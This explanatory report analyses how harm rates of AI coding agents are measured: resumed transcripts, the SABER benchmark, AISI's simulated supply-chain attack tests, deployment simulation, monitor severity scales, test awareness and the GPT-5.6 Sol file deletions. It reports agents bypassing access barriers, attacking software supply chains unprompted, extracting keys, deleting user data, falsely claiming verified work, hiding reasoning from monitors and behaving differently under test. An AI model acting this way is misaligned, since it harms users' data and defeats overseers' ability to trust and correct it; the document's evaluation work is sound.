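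A related test begins just after the agent encounters a warning in its working environment, such as an access-denied message. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI notes that most of these situations involve low stakes and that its other safeguards would plausibly stop many of the attempts. So 64 percent is a high rate of trying to get around a barrier, but it is a poor guide to how often a user would lose anything.

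### Resuming sessions that went wrong

For its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic selected transcripts that contained a destructive act, resumed the sessions and counted how often a model repeated the act. On transcripts from Opus 4.6, Opus 4.6 itself reportedly repeated it in roughly 40 percent of cases and Mythos Preview in 15 percent.

This design gives testers many examples of a rare behaviour with little effort, and the hazards come from the agent's real work rather than being invented by testers. But the rate doesn't directly measure how often the model destroys data, because every transcript in the sample already contains a failure. OpenAI also continues old sessions with new models, but one such study used ordinary internal coding tasks that it hadn't selected for harm, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in only 0.063 percent of Astra's sessions.

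Choosing past failures as test cases also overstates how often the model fails at risky moments in general. Suppose Opus 4.6 reaches a risky point in 1,000 sessions. In 100 of them, the situation gives it a 70 percent chance of doing damage, and in the other 900 the chance is 10 percent. It will do damage in about 70 + 90 = 160 sessions, or 16 percent. If the testers resume those 160 sessions, the model will repeat the act in about 49 of the 70 and 9 of the 90, for a total of 58. That is 36 percent of the resumed sessions, more than twice its average rate at risky points.

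The selection also makes comparison with another model unfair. A second model could be just as destructive overall but have its 100 weak spots in different, unrelated sessions. It would then do damage about 16 percent of the time on the first model's 160 failures, so the first model would look more than twice as dangerous.

This invented example produces almost the same gap as that reported between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview may still be safer, because two models from one company probably share many weaknesses, in which case selection would explain less of the gap. Also testing both models on cases where Mythos Preview failed would help separate a real improvement from the effect of selection.

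### SABER's workspaces

The academic benchmark *SABER* consists of 716 tasks in realistic software projects, each with its own files, settings and history. The researchers ran 13 models on them in a sandbox.

The hazards have three origins. In some tasks, the project contains malicious instructions, so a failure is a successful prompt injection. In others, there is no attacker, but the agent can do the job safely or recklessly, for example by changing part of a database or resetting all of it. In the rest, the request sounds reasonable until the agent reads a warning elsewhere in the project, such as a note that the database is in live use. A single violation rate across all three therefore combines resistance to attackers with ordinary carefulness.

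The researchers drew 455 initial tasks from older benchmarks, public reports of software vulnerabilities and programmers' routine work, and created the other 261 from templates. They kept a task only if the unsafe outcome was possible and detectable and the agent could work out the safe solution from the project itself. These rules make the test fair because no task forces an agent to fail, but they also exclude ordinary work in which nothing can go badly wrong, which is presumably most of what coding agents do.

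*SABER* defines harm broadly. A run counts as a violation if the agent carries out or recommends an unsafe action specific to the task, or if the final state of the workspace shows damage. Leaked data and unauthorised access count, as do deleted files. An agent can therefore fail by suggesting a dangerous command to the user, without destroying anything.

All 13 models committed a harmful violation in more than 54 percent of runs, including Opus 4.6, with a reported rate of 54.7 percent. No model safely completed more than 31.0 percent of the tasks. If the reported figure for Opus 4.6 is right, it avoided a violation in 45.3 percent of runs, but in at least 14 percent of all runs it did so without completing the task. As with OpenAI's avoidance-only score, part of the apparent safety comes from unfinished tasks.

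### AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for a more serious kind of overreach. It assigned the model only a cybersecurity exercise and examined whether it would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute based the test on recent incidents in which AI systems had done this to real targets. Other language models simulated everything Astra could reach, so it could do no real damage.

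The scenarios gave the model a motive and an opportunity. OpenAI says the exercise was difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. According to AISI's technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), the testers ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns, and switched off the safeguards that would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The model directing the simulation could go back to an earlier point and try a different approach, for example after Astra noticed a mistake in the simulation.

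Two different rates have been reported from this work. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12.0 percent). Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, but doesn't give the number of runs.

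At five runs per scenario, the 499 samples probably cover about 100 scenarios, with one run missing. The two publications seem to describe different sets of runs, and neither the 12.0 percent nor the 29.2 percent is a correction of the other. The 29.2 percent can't be the same 60 cases divided by a smaller total, because 60 out of 205 is 29.3 percent and 60 out of 206 is 29.1 percent. Sol's 6.3 percent doesn't fit a total of 500 either, because 31 cases would give 6.2 percent and 32 would give 6.4 percent. OpenAI's card came out more than three weeks before AISI's post and mentions that AISI was still doing follow-up experiments, so the institute may have changed the scenarios in between.

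The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. In the 60 cases, the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds. OpenAI reports that when AISI ruled it out more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 samples (0.4 percent), a thirtyfold reduction. Forecasting the rate in real use would require knowing how clearly users state such limits, and many users presumably never think to state them.

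Astra also tried to ask for permission 81 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Help Net Security explains that the automatic reply told the model to use its best judgement, and that Astra sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra might have attacked less often if a person had been there to refuse, so the rate applies mainly to agents that work unattended. Confirmation tests can also miss this failure, because an agent can ask at the right moment and still do the wrong thing when no person answers.

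Astra often considered in its reasoning that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only after correctly concluding that the environment was simulated, the test would be much weaker evidence of danger. But OpenAI points out that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. Help Net Security quotes AISI's conclusion that it is "possible" Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

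By December 2026, AISI had also tested a newer model in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which measures whether the models can break into a well-designed company network when given that task. It doesn't cover unprompted attacks on outsiders, so it can't be used to update the 29.2 percent figure.

### One model, many rates

*SABER* also gives results for its 13 models on nine older benchmarks. The table below shows some of these results for Opus 4.6 alongside its rates in the tests above. AgentHarm contains openly harmful requests, Skill-Inject contains attacks hidden in an agent's add-on skills, and SafeToolBench contains situations where the agent may use its tools unsafely.

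| Test of Claude Opus 4.6 | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Harmful requests carried out | 0.0% |
| Skill-Inject | Successful attacks | 1.2% |
| SafeToolBench | Tool use with a risk score above 10 | 37.3% |
| Resumed transcripts | Repetitions of a past destructive act | about 40% |
| SABER | Runs with an unsafe action, unsafe advice or damage | 54.7% (reported) |

Case selection probably explains most of the spread. An agent can pass AgentHarm by refusing, and Opus 4.6 refuses readily. It complied with only 32.2 percent of the safe requests in XSTest, the lowest rate of the 13 models. *SABER* suggests that over-refusal accounts for part of the low harm rates of such models. Refusing helps less when the request is an ordinary programming job and the danger is in the project files. The resumed transcripts are even harder in one respect, because Opus 4.6 had already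 failed in every one of them. Its harm rate there is still lower than on SABER, probably because the model has to repeat a destructive act for it to count as harm, while SABER counts many different actions.

The 54.7 percent figure is the share of SABER runs with at least one violation. A run may have many steps, so the model's rate per step is probably far lower.

### Comparisons between models

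OpenAI's office tests support the claim that Astra is more careful than Sol at office work, particularly without the confirmation policy. Sol's 2.9 percent in those tests cannot be compared in this way with the roughly 40 percent for Opus 4.6, which comes from resumed transcripts.

Even a large difference between models in one test may not hold in another. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol very hard cybersecurity problems and planted an easier target outside the assignment. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra did so in none. In AISI's simulation, which also combined a hard exercise with a forbidden shortcut, Astra had the higher rate, at 29.2 percent compared with Sol's 6.3 percent.

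OpenAI says it didn't build training environments to target its own test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in training. Differences in ability may help explain why Astra stays within bounds better than Sol on one test but not on the other. Completing a supply-chain attack takes skill and persistence, so a weaker model with the same inclination would succeed less often.

A ranking is more convincing if it holds across tests with different designs. *SABER* lists eight older benchmarks on which a lower score means less harm. Opus 4.6 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on four of them, lost on two and tied on two, so the choice between these models depends on which harm a customer most wants to avoid. Opus 4.6 had a lower rate than DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on all eight. That order is unlikely to reverse in ordinary use, but the size of the advantage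 varies widely between tests. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 1.3 times that of Opus 4.6 on SafeToolBench (49.5 against 37.3 percent) and 58 times as high on Skill-Inject (69.7 against 1.2 percent).

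## Forecasting behaviour by replaying real use

The tests described so far create risky situations on purpose, so their results don't account for how often those situations arise in real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method called deployment simulation, which takes its situations from real use. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. Risky situations should then appear in the sample about as often as they do in practice, so the share of bad replies can serve directly as a forecast of the rate after deployment.

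### The method

OpenAI draws user messages at random from the old model's recent traffic. It cuts each conversation off after that message and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't yet tracking, and the company adds any important ones to its list. For each category on the list, OpenAI sets a grading prompt, has another model grade the replies, and uses the share flagged as the forecast. After release, it runs the same grading prompts on the new model's real traffic and compares the two rates.

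Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate at which a new model X misbehaves when it continues conversations from an old model Y. If r(X) is the rate in X's own deployment, the forecast rests on the assumption that

r(X) ≈ r(X → Y)

The forecast can be wrong if people bring different requests to the new model, or if the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of the real product. The replay also covers only one reply per conversation, so it can miss problems that build up as the user and the model react to each other. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

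The same grader produces both rates, so a close match shows only that OpenAI can predict the grader's labels. Suppose a model misstates its work in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader flags those 10 along with 30 honest ones. The forecast and the measured rate will both be about 40 per 100,000, four times the true rate.

### The test on GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 series releases, from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, conversations with attached files and the coding agent Codex. The validation therefore doesn't cover outside customers' use of coding agents.

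The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine are misaligned actions, such as inventing a tool's results. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and filed revised ones on 20 April after making the replay more realistic. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

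The table below shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search.

| Category | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0x |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0x |
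| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7x |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5x |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5x |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21x |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate. The median error was about 1.5x, the same as OpenAI reports for all its forecasts together. The five larger errors were all underestimates, so a developer relying on those forecasts would have been too optimistic.

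Across 60 pairs from three releases, forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, assuming no change from the previous model's rates would have done about as well as the forecasts by this measure, with a correlation of roughly 0.87 for both.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with that assumption in a formal test. If the grader flags K of N replies and the forecast was p, the penalty is

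−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

This penalty is lowest when p equals the observed rate K/N. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher, and the test did not support an overall gain (p-value 0.66). The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. These two forecasts almost cancel out in the total.

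The simulation was more often more accurate than the no-change assumption where behaviour changed a lot. Its error was smaller in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues suggest that the replay has a fixed bias, which matters most when the true change is small. However, a developer finds out which behaviours changed a lot only after the release.

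The same problem affects the best-known result, which is about the direction of change. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's challenging prompts, the hard test cases in its system cards, on the nine categories that both cover. Across three releases, 13 of the observed changes were by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 percent) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54 percent). Three of the prompts' six misses were in extremism, where every model passed every test case, so the prompts predicted no change. Neither method did much better than chance on the 14 smaller changes, where the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

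### Converting test rates into forecasts

Williams and colleagues also tried the kind of adjustment that could turn a conventional test rate into a calibrated forecast. For each category, they took the challenging-prompt failure rates x and the deployment rates q of three earlier models and fitted the line

log q = α log x + β

They then used the line to turn GPT-5.4's test rate into a predicted deployment rate. For seven of the nine categories, the prediction was within about a factor of two of the observed rate. For harassment, the prediction was 47.6 cases per 100,000, which was closer to the observed 63.4 than the simulation's estimate was.

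The other two predictions were far too low. The line predicted 0.7 cases of non-violent wrongdoing against an observed 11.4, and 0.1 cases of extremism against 4.6. GPT-5.4 had failed none of the test cases in either category, so its scores gave almost no information about how often the behaviour would occur in real use. This matters to developers of agents because many of the rates they publish for injection and destructive actions are now zero.

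The simulation beat these converted rates in six of the nine categories, but the strength of that evidence depends on the version of the forecasts. With the forecasts from before the release, the advantage could easily have been chance (p = 0.13). With the revised forecasts, it looked clear (p = 0.006), but the researchers found an error in how they had calculated the converted rates. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047, and they say the result shouldn't count as confirmatory because they had already seen the outcomes.

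This experiment shows that researchers can sometimes convert test rates into usable forecasts for chat if they have deployment data from earlier models. Williams and colleagues didn't try this for agents, and three earlier models are very few for fitting a line.

### Where the errors came from

To find the cause of the bad forecasts, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. In that replay, the model and the requests are the same as in real use, so any difference from the real rate must come from the replay environment or from chance. The full error then splits into two factors:

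forecast / observed rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left-hand bracket is the prompt-distribution error, which comes from using GPT-5.2's conversations in place of GPT-5.4's. The right-hand bracket is the environment error. The two errors can partly cancel, for example if the old conversations make the forecast too high and the replay makes it too low.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay system ran the model differently from the real product, a problem OpenAI has since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what people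 will ask next year.

The prompt-distribution error may be larger for other releases, because all the models in the study were successive versions of the same chat product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do, such as a new set of tools. For a typical category, rates also varied more from week to week within one release than they did from one release to the next, although updates to OpenAI's instructions for the model may explain part of the weekly variation.

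Replay also can't detect behaviours that are missing from its sample. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore still relies on adversarial tests for rare and severe failures.

Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection with each of three models. The average error was 2.44x, compared with 1.75x for OpenAI's private data. The replay correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 percent of the time. They caution that similar public data for agents would need its own validation.

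### Forecasts after GPT-5.4

OpenAI has not tested its GPT-5.5 forecasts, which leaves an early gap in the record of checked forecasts needed to trust its method. The GPT-5.6 card reports that OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since the previous card that the GPT-5.5 forecasts no longer matched the way it measured real traffic, "making it infeasible to fairly validate them". The changes may well have improved the method. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own ChatGPT conversations with the new system, the median error was 1.2x for disallowed content and 1.5x for misaligned behaviour, but this measures only the environment error.

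OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks, and it has published forecasts it could check. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June, two weeks before the general release. It predicts, for example, that graders will find harassment in about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, and that disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent. In the model safety and alignment sections of the later Astra card, OpenAI doesn't compare these forecasts with what happened.

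### Replaying the work of coding agents

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have changed since. OpenAI could let the new model act on the live systems, but it might then cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues solved this by having another language model simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the simulator writes a plausible result. It can consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past tool calls with their results, and it has read-only access to some network services. It can also run commands in the copied code and return the real output. The original session is especially useful for reproducing faults such as a failed connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures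 often lead agents to misbehave.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees. To measure realism, they showed a judge model the real ending of a session and a simulated one, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

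The corresponding figure was 42 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, so the judge picked the real session in about 58 percent of pairs, which is still close to guessing. The scores may be lower because the replay had become less realistic, or only because the judge had improved, since OpenAI had changed the judge from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

A high realism score doesn't guarantee an accurate harm rate. Serious misbehaviour occurs in roughly one task in a thousand, so the simulator could be unconvincing in exactly those tasks without noticeably changing the average score. The simulator also has less information to draw on when the new model departs from the original session, which is presumably more likely when an agent is trying to get around a barrier than when it is doing routine work.

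As a more direct check, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding sessions with the same model. It reports that the resulting rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". As with ChatGPT, this tests the environment but not the effect of new requests. Williams and colleagues also forecast GPT-5.5's rates in internal coding but don't report the rates that followed, so the paper doesn't validate a complete forecast for agents.

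The GPT-5.6 card provides the best available evidence that the method can predict how an agent's behaviour will change. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would commit serious misbehaviour more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI says it saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored real internal use of Sol. But the card's text doesn't give either increase as a number. Some of the replayed sessions also came from a near-final version of Sol, so employees were already using the model when OpenAI ran the simulation. Unlike with GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, OpenAI doesn't report having frozen this forecast before it looked at the monitoring data.

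Even a perfect forecast of internal use might not apply to customers. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.6 results as "an additional signal about internal deployment risk" rather than "a direct measure of external deployment safety", and repeats the warning for Astra. Its staff often run the agent at the highest reasoning effort, which OpenAI suspects is one reason Sol overstepped more often. Customers who use lower settings might see less of this behaviour, but those who give an agent broad permissions and rarely check its work might see more of it, or suffer more from it.

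### The severity scale

OpenAI's monitor gives each replayed coding task a severity level from 0 to 4. Levels 1 and 2 cover common, less serious faults, such as an agent overstating its confidence or success. Level 3 is misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting cloud data without asking, switching off monitoring and uploading private data to unapproved services. Level 4 is behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor has assigned it only by mistake or in artificial tests.

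The scale rates what the agent did, not the resulting loss. OpenAI describes four of Astra's level 3 cases. In the first, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. In the second, it altered a script that blocked unreviewed code from going live. In the third, it bypassed an application's access controls to create test users. In the fourth, it gave a recurring helper far more permissions than the job required. A user could reasonably object to all four, but none of the descriptions mentions lost data or money.

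The GPT-5.6 card describes a case from real internal use that came closer to an incident. A user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others, stopped their running processes and forcibly removed working folders. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of the machines might have been lost. A count of level 3 flags gives this case the same weight as the Slack key case.

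### The result for GPT-6 Astra

For the Astra card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. It later added a similar comparison for GPT-6 Sol, another model in Astra's family. The last column below accounts only for random variation in the counts.

| New model | Tasks | Flags at level 3 or above | Flags for GPT-5.6 Sol | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
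| GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) | 53% | 30 to 69% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50,319 | 42 (0.083%) | 66 (0.131%) | 36% | 6 to 57% |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol and cites this as evidence that Astra is better aligned. The counts support that claim for these two models on these tasks. Both models worked from the same conversations with the same kind of simulated tools, so many errors in the replay should affect them about equally. Astra also had fewer flags at levels 1 and 2, in 13.62 percent of tasks compared with 19.46 percent for Sol, although it searched for credentials more often.

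The absolute rate is less certain. With 34 flags, counting error alone gives a 95 percent range of about 0.044 to 0.088 percent, or 440 to 880 flags per million similar tasks. This range doesn't include errors from monitor mistakes, unrealistic tool results or differences between OpenAI's staff and its customers, and nobody has published an estimate of how large those errors are for agents. Three-quarters of the GPT-5.4 chat forecasts were off by no more than a factor of two. An error of up to that size here would mean a rate between 0.03 and 0.13 percent instead of 0.063 percent, before allowing for chance.

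OpenAI replayed only the last turn of each task, so the flag rate is per turn, not per session. If a long session contained 20 such turns, each with an independent 0.063 percent chance of a flag, about 1.2 percent of sessions would have at least one. Neither model had a level 4 flag, but finding none in 54,218 tasks is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to about one in 18,000.

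The GPT-5.6 card shows Sol's level 3 rate only in a chart, so comparing it with Sol's later rate of 0.135 percent requires reading a value off the bars. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reads the longest bar as 0.00251, or about a quarter of a percent of coding tasks. If this is right, Sol's earlier rate was nearly twice the later one, not several times lower. Using one of the shorter bars would give a much lower figure, but if each bar covers one kind of misbehaviour, no single bar can be compared with the Astra card's total for all kinds.

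OpenAI changed several things between the two cards, and of these changes, the different mix of tasks is the most likely reason for the apparent fall in Sol's rate. The GPT-5.6 simulation used sessions from GPT-5.5 and the near-final Sol, while the Astra simulation used older tasks from several models and only those whose files OpenAI could restore. OpenAI also increased the number of misbehaviour categories from 6 to 11, but this should have raised Sol's total. A new version of Sol is a less likely explanation, because OpenAI kept the July version in Codex when it updated the model in August 2026. The rate for one model apparently changed by about as much as the difference between Sol and Astra, so only comparisons within the same card are safe.

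Astra may also have received fewer flags because the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. The monitor relies largely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before and between actions. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had warned in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol that a sharp fall in observed misbehaviour could mean later models "have learned to evade detection".

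Suppose the monitor caught 90 percent of Sol's serious misbehaviour and raised no false alarms. Astra would then be just as bad as Sol only if the monitor caught about 42 percent of Astra's cases. That would be a steep drop, particularly since OpenAI finds that many highly destructive actions are obvious even without the reasoning. A smaller drop could still explain part of the improvement. If the monitor caught 70 percent of Astra's cases, for example, the true reduction would be about 40 percent instead of 53.

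### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested, can distort any of these rates. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will misbehave less often in tests than in deployment. A model can also misbehave more often in tests if it is less careful in environments it identifies as simulated.

Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a fresh copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of those from real ChatGPT use and 5.1 percent of the replayed ones. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

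A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about it during the test. In 26.8 percent of runs testing for scheming (secretly working against its developers), GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 1.2 percent of runs testing for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), 0.018 percent of real conversations and 0.007 percent of replayed ones. For chat, replaying real conversations therefore seems to remove most of the problem of models thinking they are being tested.

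It worked less well for Astra's coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks and Sol's in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original sessions. OpenAI notes that the comparison is inexact because the original sessions came from several models. It also found that reasoning about grading and oversight was almost equally common in real and simulated use. When it excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer level 3 flags than Sol. Voiced suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but the filter can't remove tasks in which a model noticed the simulation and didn't write it down. The realism score can't rule this out either, because Sol was the judge and Astra may notice flaws that Sol misses.

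Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, tested a near-final version of Astra in six artificial environments over three days and had a harder time interpreting its results. In one, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate was about 210 times Astra's, whereas in the replayed coding tasks it was only about twice as high. The two tests measure different behaviours, so both ratios may be right, but a customer can't use the larger one to predict how much safer Astra will be at ordinary work.

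Across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at its second-highest reasoning effort and 50.6 percent at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned.

Adjusting for voiced awareness alone would not change Astra's 0.17 percent rate very much. If Astra recognised the labelling task as a test in half of the runs and behaved perfectly in all of those, its rate in the other half would be 0.34 percent, still about a hundredth of Sol's. Apollo's caution is justified mainly because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every conventional test when asked, but mentioned being tested in at most about a quarter of runs. If Astra silently recognised 99 percent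 of the runs as a test and behaved well in all of them, the same 17 cases would imply a rate of 17 percent in the runs it believed were real.

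## What is observed after release

A developer can check a harm rate measured in testing only against what it learns from real use, either by running a monitor over the agent's sessions or by waiting for users to report damage. A monitor counts all sessions as well as the ones it flags as harmful, but it misses any harm it doesn't recognise. User reports describe actual losses but rarely come with a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

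### What a monitor counts

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents flags very different kinds of behaviour, so a single flagged rate can cover a possible loss of work, a false research claim and a security breach. Besides the cleanup of the wrong virtual machines, OpenAI describes two cases in the GPT-5.6 card. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when its script had only filled in the expected answer. In the other, a job couldn't read its cloud files, so Sol searched hidden credential caches, copied access tokens to another machine and restarted the job.

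The share of cases that a monitor misses can change from one model to the next. OpenAI tests this on agent runs with known outcomes, scoring the monitor on both the share of bad runs it catches and the share of good runs it correctly passes. A monitor that read only the chain of thought scored much higher on destructive actions by Sol than by GPT-5.5, because Sol describes its planned deletions more explicitly. OpenAI notes that this indicates "increased observability, not necessarily increased incidence".

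This complicates OpenAI's best evidence that it can forecast agents' behaviour, which is that serious misbehaviour rose by similar amounts in the replay and in monitored internal use. If the monitor caught 40 percent of the old model's destructive acts and 80 percent of the new one's, the rate of flagged acts would double in both the replay and internal use, even if the two models were equally destructive. The match would then show that the replay reproduces the rate of flagged acts, not that destructive acts became more common. Destructive acts are only one kind of serious misbehaviour, so this effect may explain only a small part of the increase.

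For some other failures, the bias is in the opposite direction. In tests with broken tools or impossible coding tasks, the monitor caught a smaller share of Sol's failures than of GPT-5.5's. Sol often treated the fault as temporary in its reasoning and presented unverified work as finished only in its final message. A monitor that doesn't read the final message will therefore undercount false claims of success. Averaged over all the tests, the two models were about equally easy to monitor, but that average can't correct the rate for any one kind of harm.

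A monitor can also miss the most serious event. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets, during cybersecurity evaluations. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week later. Any rate OpenAI calculated from its alerts during that week would have omitted the breach.

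A developer could estimate how much its monitor misses by comparing it with a second source, such as user complaints. If the monitor flags 40 harmful sessions, users complain about 20, and 10 appear on both lists, the monitor has caught half of the sessions that users complained about. If it catches the same share of all harmful sessions, the true total is about 80. That estimate is probably too low, because obvious damage is easiest for both users and monitors to detect.

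### The GPT-5.6 file deletions

The general release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 was close to a natural test of its system card. In the card, OpenAI warned that the model went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, and that coding agents could carelessly destroy more than the task requires. It advised users to supervise the agent, particularly in long sessions, but described the absolute rates as low.

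The card's own test of destructive actions gave a much weaker signal, with Sol scoring only slightly below GPT-5.5. That test covers conflicting edits inside a project, whereas the best-known deletion after the release happened in a user's home directory, which holds all of that person's files.

The investor Matt Shumer reported that deletion the day after the release. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), he was using Codex in a highly autonomous mode for a cleanup task. A sub-agent reviewing the work got a folder's location wrong and deleted most of his home directory before he stopped it. Three days later, the developer Bruno Lemos reported that Sol had deleted his production database. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot in which the agent wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which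 cleared the tables. A third user, Joey Kudish, recovered his files from backups.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, soon published an explanation, quoted in Willison (2026). OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode, without the sandbox or auto review, a check that rejects high-risk actions. Sol tried to point HOME, the system variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, at a temporary folder, but mistakenly deleted the real home directory. Presumably HOME still had its usual value when Sol ran the cleanup command.

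This explanation fits Shumer's case but not Lemos's, in which the agent ran the wrong tests. Some accounts also overstate OpenAI's finding. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* says that the deletions almost always occur in full-access mode, and Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) claims that none of the reported deletions happened inside the sandbox or in modes that require approval. OpenAI said only "most commonly".

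The sandbox would probably have saved most of Shumer's files, because by default it blocks changes outside the project. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026) explains that the standard settings protect the project's .git folder, which stores its saved versions, so the user could restore any saved work the agent deleted inside the project. They also block network access, which should keep an agent away from a remote database unless the user allows the connection. The same mistake by the same model can therefore lead to either an error message or the loss of nearly all of a person's files, depending on the permission mode.

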